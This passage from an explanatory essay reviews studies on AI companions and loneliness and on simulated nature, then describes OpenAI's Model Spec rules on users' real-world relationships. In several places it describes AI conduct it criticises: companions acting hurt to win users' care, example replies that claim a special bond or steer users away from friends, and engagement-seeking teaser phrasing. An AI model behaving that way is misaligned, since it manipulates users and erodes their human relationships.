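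3. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher, after the researchers allowed for their well-being a year earlier.

Multiplying the last two numbers gives the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through in-person time. For this part, one standard deviation more chatbot use went with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, which is a very small difference. Once the researchers accounted for in-person time, the remaining link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

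However, the researchers asked about in-person time only at follow-up, in the same survey as the later chatbot use and well-being, so the data fit a different order of events just as well. For example, a person whose closest friend moves away might then see fewer people, feel worse and spend more evenings on Character.ai. In the data, that person would look the same as someone whose chatbot use had reduced their time with friends.

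Another problem is that 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of these losses probably had an ordinary cause, since 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment service. But participants with higher well-being were less likely to return, and so were those who had used chatbots more intensively. The study therefore has the least information about heavy users who were doing well, and their absence could make heavy use look more harmful than it is. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but no such correction can fully recover what the missing people would have reported.

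The study gives better evidence about how chatbot use changes over time. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to treat them as companions a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had originally used them. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at follow-up, the number who described theirs in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some people who started for entertainment apparently came to use chatbots for company.

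Zhang and colleagues also raise a harm that none of these surveys measured. When someone spends the evening with a chatbot, a friend they might have called misses out on company too.

#### Telling a chatbot personal things

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier survey by much the same team, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The team questioned 1,131 Character.ai users once. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with one.

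People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being, and the gap was wider among those who told the chatbot more about themselves. Heavier use overall, however, was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot. But people with few close ties had lower well-being to about the same degree whether or not they used chatbots this way, so there was no sign that chatbots made up for missing friends.

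Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the survey, told Stanford (2026) that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI." A single survey can't show this, because it doesn't measure how people felt before they started using AI. The conversations users shared with the researchers suggest that many had been struggling for other reasons. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. Someone in that state would report low well-being whether they had confided in an AI or in another person.

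The finding about disclosure also depends on how the researchers identified companionship. It appeared when they used people's stated main reason for using chatbots, but when they used people's descriptions of the relationship instead, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Relief that may not last

Experiments that give people a chatbot have produced more encouraging results, at least over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The relief came mainly from feeling heard. People kept getting it over a week of daily use, but it did not build up from day to day.

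Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, ran a longer comparison with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some students texted every day with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be consistently supportive. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student or wrote a short journal entry. Loneliness fell most among those who texted with another student, and the Association for Psychological Science reports that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

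The comparison may have favoured the human. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) notes that students in the human group had briefly met their partners in person, that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, and that another student may offer the prospect of further contacts. The last of these is an advantage of human company rather than a flaw in the experiment, because a new acquaintance can take you to a party where you may meet other people.

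In a third experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness or social health. Ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends, so we can infer little from this result about someone who talks to a companion for three hours every evening.

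These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an hour even if a habit of such conversations slightly reduces contact with people over several weeks. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the student experiment, compares chatbots to potato chips. She thinks it is reasonable to eat chips if you are starving and have nothing else, but not to let them replace better food.

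### Which comes first?

Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or each may reinforce the other. Something else could also cause both loneliness and AI use, such as a long illness that keeps a person at home with a phone. A survey that questions people only once can't separate these explanations, because lonely people would use chatbots more under any of them.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether changes in chatbot use tend to come before or after changes in isolation. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Participants answered up to four surveys, four months apart, about how isolated they felt and how often they used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life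 decisions. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. This is the pattern we would expect if isolation and chatbot use reinforced each other.

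The evidence that isolation predicts later chatbot use is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use predicts later isolation. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. Dunn's explanation is that this broader sense of connection is fairly stable, so a few months of chatting would hardly change it. Alternatively, chatbots may have little or no effect on isolation, and the first result may have been partly luck. The researchers urge caution because the analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance.

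They also asked about major life events, such as moving house or breaking up with a partner, which might cause both loneliness and chatbot use. These events did not predict more chatbot use. But a questionnaire can't cover every possible cause, and a list of events would miss depression that develops slowly.

Random assignment controls for such hidden causes. If a coin toss decides who uses AI, depressed people should be equally common in both groups. Experiments are therefore the best way to find out whether AI makes people lonelier. They are less useful for finding out whether loneliness leads people to use AI, because researchers cannot ethically make randomly chosen participants lonely for a year. Repeated surveys are better suited to that question.

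Random assignment is also less useful for measuring the effects of chatbot use if researchers don't assign how much people use the chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned nearly a thousand people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, so the lonelier ones may have chatted for longer. The random assignment can show whether the versions and types of conversation had different effects, but not what would have happened without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

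The other studies also lack comparisons that would help to settle the question.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Useful comparison it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI and one day without it | People who give up something else, such as video, for the same pay |
| Zhang and colleagues, 12-month study | Heavier and lighter users of Character.ai | Similar people who use no companion |
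| Zhang and colleagues, single survey | Companionship and other uses of Character.ai | The same people before they started |
| Folk and Dunn | The same adults every four months | People whom chance assigns to avoid chatbots |
| OpenAI and MIT trial | Different versions of ChatGPT and kinds of conversation | People with no chatbot |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A companion, a stranger and solitary activities | A close friend |
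| Li and colleagues | A chatbot, a fellow student and a journal | People with no daily task |
| Guingrich and Graziano | A companion and word games | A human partner |

De Freitas and colleagues found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a stranger did, but they didn't compare it with a close friend. That comparison matters for people who say they want real friends, because few people who miss their friends would be satisfied with a stranger.

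Lonely people probably turn to AI, and AI use probably also makes people lonelier, but the evidence for the first effect is stronger. Folk and Dunn found it on both of their measures, and it fits the link between having a small social circle and using Character.ai for companionship. The evidence that AI use increases loneliness comes mainly from one well-designed experiment, which found a small effect. That experiment covered general use of AI assistants, and nobody has yet shown as rigorously what happens when people give up an AI companion.

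### Practice and support

Using AI can also lead people back to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Since both groups used AI, the benefit came from the preparation and not from the chatbot's company. Dunn thinks the preparation mostly helped people work out how to begin.

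Companions may provide practice of this kind even when people use them for romance. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed sixteen young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. One woman called hers "a trial run". Her companion spent the summer before college telling her she was funny and should talk to people, and she credited it with helping her make friends she would otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. Another learned to tell a boyfriend straight away when he had upset her, so she didn't explode later.

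The same interviews contain clear accounts of displacement. One woman said that talking to her AI had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that". Another felt that her AI companion had already given her an ideal relationship, and thought she could now accept a marriage without love. A man who had dated the chatbot Grok compared the people he met with it and noticed their faults more quickly. Some participants described both effects. One had become more patient with other people's anger but found it harder to comfort anyone, because she had grown used to receiving comfort without giving it.

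Chen and Hiniker recruited people who had formed these relationships, often through online communities devoted to them, so the interviews can't show how common either outcome is. But they do show that a companion can prepare someone for human relationships and also reduce their interest in them. The long-term effect may depend on whether the person uses the new skills with other people.

Talking to an AI companion helps some people right away, and it made time with family easier for one autistic man in the study. He saw his therapist twice a week but sometimes had a meltdown between appointments. His family would suggest that he use Kindroid, his companion app. He would go to his room, talk to his AI boyfriends for about twenty minutes and return to the living room feeling better.

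Other participants used AI because they had few people to turn to. One man went back to his AI companions after about a year away because he was lonely, and said he would need them less if he had a more active social life or a partner.

Some evidence suggests that artificial company benefits older people, many of whom have lost friends or can't easily go out. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, includes a study in which people aged 75 and over reported less loneliness after using an Amazon voice assistant. In another study, people who received a parrot-shaped robot became less lonely than a control group. The review covers only a handful of such studies, but because these devices are much simpler than current chatbots, the results suggest that the benefit does not depend on fluent conversation.

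Students may benefit too. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with an AI wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. The comparison doesn't show whether a weekly phone call would have worked as well or better, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if the companion had displaced time with other people.

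It is still unclear whether the loneliest people gain or lose the most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher well-being, especially if they were very lonely. This conflicts with the American survey of Character.ai users, which could be explained by differences in culture, in the products or in who chose to use them. Neither study can show cause and effect. Dunn says researchers don't yet know whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and considers the question urgent because companies are already offering chatbots to them.

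AI use may also improve a person's mood while weakening their relationships. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which companions that imitate emotional intelligence were associated with better mental health but weaker offline relationships. Both associations were stronger for companions that used augmented reality, which places digital images in the user's surroundings, than for those that used text. A person who mainly wants to feel calmer might reasonably accept this tradeoff, but someone who wants closer friendships would be getting less of what they want, even if their mood improved.

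### Attachment and dependence

If people form strong bonds with AI companions, a short trial with an unfamiliar chatbot may underestimate both how much comfort companions provide and how much time with other people they displace. De Freitas argues that many users do form such bonds. He applies attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain how infants depend on their caregivers. People who are attached to someone try to stay close to them, suffer when separated, turn to them for comfort, and gain the confidence to do things on their own. De Freitas believes users of AI companions show all four signs.

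The evidence is strongest that users feel close to AI companions and are distressed by losing them. In research by De Freitas and colleagues, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, though less than the loss of a pet. They were predicting their own grief, but forum posts did become sadder after Replika removed a feature that many users valued. As De Freitas acknowledges, there is weaker evidence that companions give people confidence in the rest of their lives.

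De Freitas also suggests that AI companions may displace other people by taking up users' patience and concern, as well as their time. Some companions act hurt or lonely, which may lead users to look after them and leave less care for a sister or a neighbour. No one has tested this directly. De Freitas predicts that if he is right, users who feel responsible for their companion will withdraw from people more than users who only seek comfort from it.

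People can show signs of attachment without being addicted. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants compared their relationships to a drug, and one skipped classes to chat with her companion. These accounts describe a loss of control, but they are not diagnoses of addiction. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 scoping review, concludes that researchers have documented "dependency-like use" and displacement in some groups but have not measured how often AI causes them in the wider population.

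Most people who use AI for ordinary tasks seem able to stop for a while. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 81% of the two-week group who completed the final survey went the full fourteen days without AI. They had agreed to the break in advance and were paid for it, and few used AI mainly for company. A similar experiment with Replika or Character.ai users would show how many people find a companion harder to give up, and whether they spend the time they get back with friends or alone.

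## Can simulated nature replace the outdoors?

Technology can displace time outdoors as well as time with other people. Researchers can study the effects of replacing time outdoors more directly, because they can film a forest, take some participants there and show the film to the others. In most of these comparisons, the real forest improves mood more than the film does. The difference is smaller for stress, and a film can still help people who would otherwise be looking at a wall.

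### A window, a screen and a wall

Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008), in *A Plasma Display Window?*, compared three versions of the same university office. Thirty participants sat by a glass window with a view of nature, thirty sat by a plasma screen showing live, high-definition video of essentially the same view, and thirty faced a blank wall. The Center for Health Design (2015) adds that the participants were undergraduates aged 18 to 34.

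Each participant did six activities, such as proofreading, thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, or waiting. Before each activity, a researcher's instructions raised the participant's heart rate. The team then measured how quickly it fell during the first 60 seconds of the activity.

Heart rates fell faster by the window than by the wall, but the screen did no better than the wall. Participants who looked out of the window for longer also tended to recover faster, and the researchers found no such link for the screen.

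The experiment has some weaknesses. Installing the screen took so much work that the team ran all the screen sessions in the first five weeks and all the window sessions in the next five. As a result, the team could not assign people to the three groups fully at random. Only the window let in daylight, which may be calming in itself, although the amount of light on a given day made no detectable difference. Each group had only thirty people, so the researchers could also have missed a small benefit from the screen.

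The screen may have failed because it looked flat and the view did not shift when people moved their heads. According to The Psychologist, the researchers thought it more likely that people were affected by knowing the view was less real. They could test this by showing everyone the same live feed but telling some viewers it was computer-generated, much as Rubin and colleagues gave the same messages different labels.

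### Positive and negative mood

*An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart* (Browning, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) combined six experiments with 296 participants in total. Each experiment compared an outdoor place with pictures or video of it or a very similar place, and used the same mood questionnaire before and after.

Positive mood improved more outdoors than in the simulations, by a large difference of 0.87 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each setting, the one who had been outdoors would show the greater improvement about 73% of the time. With most of the simulations, positive mood fell.

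Negative mood, such as nervousness or irritability, generally fell both outdoors and in simulated nature. It fell 0.28 standard deviations more outdoors, but that difference could be due to chance. Simulated nature therefore seems better at easing bad feelings than at producing good ones.

The questionnaire may partly explain this pattern. Its positive items include feeling alert, active, enthusiastic and strong, so someone who became pleasantly drowsy in a headset would get a lower score. None of the experiments stressed participants first, so many may have had little to recover from. In one experiment, 19 of 26 people had symptoms resembling motion sickness.

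#### The same forest, twice

In *Spending time in a forest vs. a virtual forest simulation*, Kühn, Lederer and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce more of the experience. They recruited 48 adults who scored high on a test of sensitivity to their surroundings. Participants spent 40 minutes in a forest near Freiburg and, a week before or after, 40 minutes in a seminar room wearing headsets that showed a 360-degree film of the same forest, with recorded forest sounds and the scent of spruce oil.

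| Measure | Change in the forest | Change with the film |
|---|---|---|
| How participants felt afterwards (−3 to 3) | +1.94 | +0.33 |
| Anxiety (20 to 80) | −11.6 | −3.2 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | −7.9 | −3.5 |
| Blood pressure | None detected | None detected |

In interviews, participants said they missed touching things, breathing fresh air and moving around. One compared the film to "looking at an animated picture". The film was a six-and-a-half-minute clip played about six times, and people noticed the repetition. A longer and sharper film might have narrowed the gap. Highly sensitive people may also notice missing details more than most.

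A trial with older people found a smaller difference between real and simulated nature. Chou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Virtual Reality–Based Natural Environment Intervention on Attention and Mood*, randomly assigned 120 people aged 65 and over in Taipei to spend 20 minutes sitting in a park, watching a 360-degree film of the park or sitting in a built-up area. On a positive-mood scale from 10 to 50, the park group improved by 3.9 points more than the city group, and the film group by 2.8 points more. On a test of remembering digits, the film group improved more than the city group, but the park group did not.

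The researchers compared each nature group with the city group but didn't compare the nature groups with each other. The estimate for the film is also so imprecise that the film could have been as good as the park or barely better than the city. Still, the trial shows that a film can improve older people's mood, at least briefly.

### Stress

*The effects of digital nature and actual nature on stress reduction*, a meta-analysis, found that stress fell in both real and digital nature, with no significant difference between them. The two may still differ in effect, because the studies varied in quality and a meta-analysis can miss a small difference. Browning and colleagues did not combine results for stress, because the studies they found had measured it in too many different ways.

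*A systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of virtual reality nature effects* describes an experiment by Browning, Mimnaugh and colleagues in which a headset and the outdoors lowered skin conductance, a measure of stress based on sweating, by similar amounts, but only the outdoors improved positive mood. *Access to Nature via Virtual Reality*, a short review, however, concludes from three studies that virtual nature provides nearly the same benefits as real nature.

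People may also misjudge how much a simulation has calmed them. *Brief virtual nature exposure and acute stress* reports a randomised experiment in which participants said afterwards that virtual nature had helped them prepare for a stressful task and recover from it. But they did not show significantly less stress, either physically or in their reports at the time, than people who saw a virtual indoor scene. The experiment could not rule out a small benefit, but a developer who relied on users' reviews of a virtual forest could still overestimate how much it relaxes them.

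### Feeling connected to nature

Some people go outdoors to feel part of the living world, and calm alone would not satisfy them. Mayer, Frantz and colleagues (2009), in *Why is nature beneficial?*, measured this sense of connection in three studies. Some participants walked in a natural setting for 15 minutes, while others walked in a city or watched videos of natural or urban places. Exposure to nature made people feel more connected to it, improved their mood and attention, and helped them reflect on a problem in their lives. Real nature had stronger effects than video.

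Feeling more connected to nature explained part of the benefit, but improved attention did not. This suggests that a simulation may work less well partly because it produces less of that feeling. However, the people outdoors were walking while the others watched a video, so exercise may also have contributed.

Simulations can create some connection to nature. *Effects of Digital Nature Interventions on Positive Psychological Outcomes* (Poudel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reviews 67 publications, including studies in which people felt closer to nature after walking through a virtual landscape or experiencing life as a growing tree. In one study, an interactive virtual environment increased connection more than a flat video did.

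### People who cannot go outside

For a hospital patient who can't leave the ward, the useful comparison is between a nature film and whatever else the patient could look at, rather than between the film and a real forest.

Van den Berg, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological recovery from viewing nature and urban settings*, report the largest experiment of this kind. Ten laboratories repeated an influential 1991 study by Roger Ulrich and colleagues with 959 participants. Each participant watched a ten-minute video of industrial accidents, then a ten-minute video of a forest, a stream, a pedestrian area or traffic.

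On a five-point scale, positive mood recovered by 0.88 points after videos of nature, 0.59 after videos of pedestrian areas and 0.46 after videos of traffic. Anger also fell more with nature than with traffic, but fear and sadness fell by similar amounts whichever video people watched. Skin conductance showed no advantage for nature, but changes in heart rhythm suggested that the forest video briefly helped the body calm down. The stream video did not have this effect, and the researchers suspect that it was too loud. Van den Berg told Dolan that the effects were modest and short-term (*A classic psychology study on the calming effects of nature*, 2026).

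Images of nature may also relieve pain. The University of Vienna's *Nature exposure is associated with reduced self-reported pain* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 62 studies with 4,439 participants. Most of the studies looked at short-term pain in medical settings or experiments. Exposure to nature, in forms ranging from pictures to virtual reality, was associated with small to moderate reductions in self-reported pain. Some studies compared nature with no images at all, so part of the benefit may have come from having something to look at.

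Results for people in care are encouraging but uneven. Poudel and colleagues describe a study in which virtual nature made care-home residents less apathetic but did not significantly improve their mood. In another, all the veterans with dementia who tried virtual reality therapy chose to have more sessions.

Simulated nature can also upset people who have no alternative. Browning and colleagues note that it may remind prisoners of the freedom they have lost. But simulated nature avoids the risks of pollen, infections and falls, which may make it the better choice for some patients. Other people dislike being outdoors. *Can Simulated Nature Support Mental Health?* suggests that how strongly someone reacts to mud or animal droppings may affect how much they benefit from virtual nature.

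### Why people may choose the substitute anyway

People who would enjoy the outdoors more may still choose a simulation because they don't expect to enjoy going out. *Underestimating Nearby Nature* (Nisbet and Zelenski, 2011) reports two experiments that tested such expectations. *We underestimate the benefits of nature* (Jarrett, 2011) describes the first, which involved 150 students at Carleton University in Ottawa. Half took a 17-minute walk, either along a canal to an arboretum or through the tunnels that connect campus buildings. The other half only predicted how they would feel after one of these walks.

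Students who walked outdoors were in a better mood than those who walked through the tunnels, even though the temperature was between 2.5 and 14.6°C. Students who made predictions expected the outdoor walk to be less pleasant than it was and the tunnel walk to be more pleasant. In the second experiment, people made the same mistakes when predicting a walk they then took themselves.

If people make this mistake when they choose between a real forest and a virtual one, their choices will be a poor guide to what they would enjoy. The virtual forest is also easier to choose, since it starts at once and doesn't require a coat or a bus ride. Someone might choose it every evening for a month even though they would have enjoyed real walks more.

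However, Nisbet and Zelenski did not ask participants to choose between the walks, and neither walk was a simulation. Later research also casts some doubt on whether people underestimate how good nature will make them feel. Crawford (2020), in *Affective forecasting*, compared natural and urban settings in three studies, one of them with virtual settings, and did not conclusively show this underestimation.

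### Does virtual nature lead people outside?

A virtual forest could make someone want to visit a real one, or it could satisfy that wish. The findings on connection to nature give some reason to expect the first, because people who feel closer to nature may seek it out. In one study that Poudel and colleagues reviewed, awe-inspiring virtual nature led people to do more for the environment in social ways, but not in their personal habits.

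But people who feel connected to nature straight after a video may not go for a walk the following weekend. In the reviewed studies, researchers most often measured stress, anxiety, mood, connection and how restorative the experience felt, rather than later visits to real nature. Jarrett notes that, in 2011, researchers had no evidence that even time in real nature changed people's attachment to it in the long term.

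The best-known evidence for displacement concerns screens in general. In 2006, the ecologists Oliver Pergams and Patricia Zaradic reported that visits per person to US national parks had fallen since the late 1980s as people spent more time on films, video games and the internet. Much else changed over those years, so the two trends may be largely unrelated. A better test would randomly give some people access to virtual landscapes for several months and record how often everyone went outdoors.

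### Does a perfect copy lack anything?

If a simulation eventually felt exactly like a forest, could it replace one? Philosophers and planners argued about a physical version of this question long before virtual reality became common.

In *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973), the planner Martin Krieger argued that there may be very little wrong with them. He thought that people learn from their culture which places count as natural, rare or worth visiting, so they could also learn to enjoy artificial ones. He was also concerned about fairness, because preserving remote wilderness mostly benefits people who can afford to go there. He thought the money might do more good if planners spent it on pleasant places for everyone else.

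In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot argued against the claim that it is acceptable for a company to destroy a landscape if it later restores the land to the same condition. He compared the restored land to a forged painting. A forgery can look identical to the original and still be worth less, because we value the original partly for who made it and when. Similarly, he argued, we value a wild place partly because natural processes formed it over a long, unbroken history, which a company cannot restore by replacing the trees.

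Elliot also argued that learning where something came from can reasonably change how we value it, even if it looks the same as before. For example, someone might admire a delicate bone carving until they discover that its maker killed a person for the bone.

One objection to Elliot is that being natural doesn't make something good, since diseases are natural too. He accepted this and claimed only that a natural origin adds to the value of some places. It is harder to say how much it adds, and Elliot's argument doesn't show that a person should give up much comfort or money to see an original forest instead of a copy.

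Krieger mostly asked what visitors get from a place, whereas Elliot asked what the place itself is worth. Their arguments conflict less over a virtual forest than over a mine, because someone can explore a virtual forest without anyone cutting down a real one. A real forest also has uses that do not depend on visitors' experiences. Browning and colleagues point out that it provides a home for other species and helps supply clean water.

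Krieger's argument also has a weakness. If planners can teach people to be satisfied with plastic trees, that satisfaction is poor evidence that people have lost nothing.

### Forgetting what has gone

Peter Kahn, who led the window experiment, thinks people are already losing their sense of what nature can be. He calls this *environmental generational amnesia*. Children treat the nature they grow up with as normal, even if it is degraded, and use it to judge later losses. Each generation therefore starts from a lower standard. Conservationists call a similar process *shifting baselines*, a term the marine biologist Daniel Pauly introduced in 1995.

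*The Human Relation With Nature and Technological Nature* (Kahn, Severson and Ruckert, 2009) extends the idea to screens and other technology. According to NAAEE's summary of the paper, technological nature provides some but not all of the benefits of real nature, and if people gradually get used to it, they may forget that anything is missing.

Kahn developed the idea from interviews with children in Houston in the 1990s. Many understood what air pollution was but didn't think Houston had a problem with it, although the city was among the most polluted in the United States. We would expect this if children treat the air they know as normal. But the interviews took place at one point in time, so they cannot show standards falling from one generation to the next.

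A study in Yorkshire provides stronger evidence. Mongabay's *Researchers interview villagers in Yorkshire to prove the unreliability of people's perception* (2009) describes it as the first empirical test of shifting baselines. Sarah Papworth and her colleagues asked villagers about local birds, past and present, and compared their answers with records of how bird numbers had changed. Younger villagers knew less about the birds of the past, and some people seemed to have forgotten changes they had lived through.

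The study supports the claim that people lose track of what has disappeared from nature, but it doesn't show that screens make this worse. Screens might even help, since old recordings can show people birds that no longer live nearby. To test Kahn's fear about technology, researchers would need to compare people who had similar access to real nature but grew up with different amounts of virtual nature.

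### AI-generated landscapes

Very little of this research is directly about AI-generated worlds. The main experiments used live video, photographs or films of real places. Poudel and colleagues list virtual reality, flat screens, projections with scent and sound, phone apps and recordings among the formats in their review, but not AI-generated worlds. The studies they reviewed came out between 2020 and 2025, before Google released Genie 4. Some used computer-generated landscapes, but designers usually build such scenes in advance.

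A generated forest might work better than the films in these experiments. Users can explore it, so it need not repeat every six and a half minutes, and research on interactive environments suggests that this could improve mood and connection. But on an ordinary screen it would still lack the fresh air and the feel of moss and bark that people in the Freiburg trial missed. It also may not show a real place, as the live feed on Kahn's plasma screen did. Researchers could begin by repeating the Freiburg trial with a generated forest instead of the film, then checking how often participants visit real woods over the following months.

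## What do developers' rules and laws require?

Developers and lawmakers have written many rules about AI companionship but very few about artificial landscapes. Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Lawmakers have mostly required companies to give warnings, prepare for emergencies and protect children.

### OpenAI's limit on relationships

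In October, OpenAI (2025) added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. Under this section, the assistant should support a person's "connection to the wider world", even when that person treats it as a companion. It may not take part in any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". It also may not flirt or push for more closeness on its own initiative.

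Four examples show how to apply the rule. In one, a user says they are developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks whether that is okay. The acceptable reply treats the feelings as natural, and as fine if they don't affect the user's real-life relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters. The unacceptable reply claims a special connection and tells the user not to worry about other people.

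In another example, a user says they feel like giving up on their friends, who never understand them. In the acceptable reply, the assistant sympathises and says a short break can help, but warns that talking to nobody may leave the user lonelier. It then suggests telling the friends how they feel or talking to someone else they trust. In the unacceptable reply, the assistant agrees that people are disappointing and suggests focusing on what the user already has with the assistant.

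A third user asks whether to end a relationship. The assistant should help them think about what has changed rather than decide for them.

The last example is closest to the November request. A user says they feel a little lonely tonight. In the acceptable reply, the assistant offers to talk and asks what would help most, without mentioning friends. In the unacceptable one, it says it wishes it could hold the user and claims that talking to them makes it happy. OpenAI therefore allows the assistant to keep a lonely person company and doesn't expect it to send them to a friend first.

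The rule concerns effects on the user's relationships, but its examples cover only what the assistant writes. An assistant could avoid all the unacceptable replies and still displace time with other people, as mostly practical use seemed to do in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. An assistant may also be unable to tell when it is breaking the rule, because a single conversation rarely shows whether someone's desire for human company is shrinking.

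### What root-level authority means

A model can receive conflicting instructions from OpenAI, from a company that has built an app on the model, and from the person using the app. The Model Spec ranks them by authority:

1. *Root* rules come only from OpenAI's published document and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. *System* rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
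3. *Developer* instructions come from the company that built the app.
4. *User* instructions come from the person chatting.
5. *Guidelines* are defaults that the context can override, even if nobody asks for a change.

"Respect real-world ties" is a root rule, so neither a companion app built on an OpenAI model nor its users can instruct the model to turn users against their friends. Users can still ask for a warm tone or a pet name, because those requests don't by themselves undermine relationships.

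OpenAI mostly reserves root rules for dangers such as catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. It puts as many instructions as it can at the guideline level, partly to avoid paternalism. Making the rule on relationships a root rule is therefore a strong commitment. The next section considers whether that rule is paternalistic.

A user's own wish for real friends has much less authority. The September remark and the November request both come from the user, so they have equal authority. In the 2025 text, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority if the two conflict. If we treat the remark as an instruction and apply this rule mechanically, the assistant should keep the user company and disregard the September remark.

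Under other parts of the text, however, the assistant should consider the user's history and underlying intent. When it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant, taking into account how much time has passed. It may also "politely push back" on a request that seems to go against the user's best interests, as long as it respects their final decision.

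But the assistant must not pursue the user's long-term goals on its own initiative. OpenAI gives the example of a user having trouble with a peer. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer, but must never contact the peer by itself. In November, it could mention the user's friends and then chat for the evening, but it could not text one of them to arrange a visit.

### The October 2026 revision

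A year later, OpenAI reorganised the whole document and announced the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The most relevant addition to OpenAI's Model Spec is a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A remembered wish to see friends is evidence of this kind. The revision also makes supporting human agency a default. Newsroom America describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

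The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The limit on relationships therefore probably remains in substance, although its wording may have changed.

Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 example about loneliness has the same problem, since it contrasts a sensible question with a gushing declaration of affection. A more useful example would involve a user who has said they want to see their friends but asks for a tenth evening of chat in a row.

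Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges the models people use do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and that models may behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

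### Time on site

OpenAI also says it is committed to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", and attributes this commitment to the Model Spec section "No other objectives". The October 2025 version of that section bars the model from pursuing any goal beyond its instructions, and gives revenue and selling upgrades as examples. It does not mention time on site, but the general ban is broad enough to cover it.

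Whether time is "non-beneficial" depends on the user. Two hours spent practising for a job interview are probably beneficial. Two hours of company may also benefit someone who is housebound, but may be a poor use of the evening for someone who wanted to go out. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to know what each user wants, and it can't learn that from average time per user.

The commitment is partly about how OpenAI trains its models, so outsiders can't check it just by reading replies, though they can sometimes see changes that fit it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a March 2026 update reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing encourages users to send another message whether or not they need to. But OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone and did not say it was meant to shorten conversations.

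### Stricter rules for teenagers

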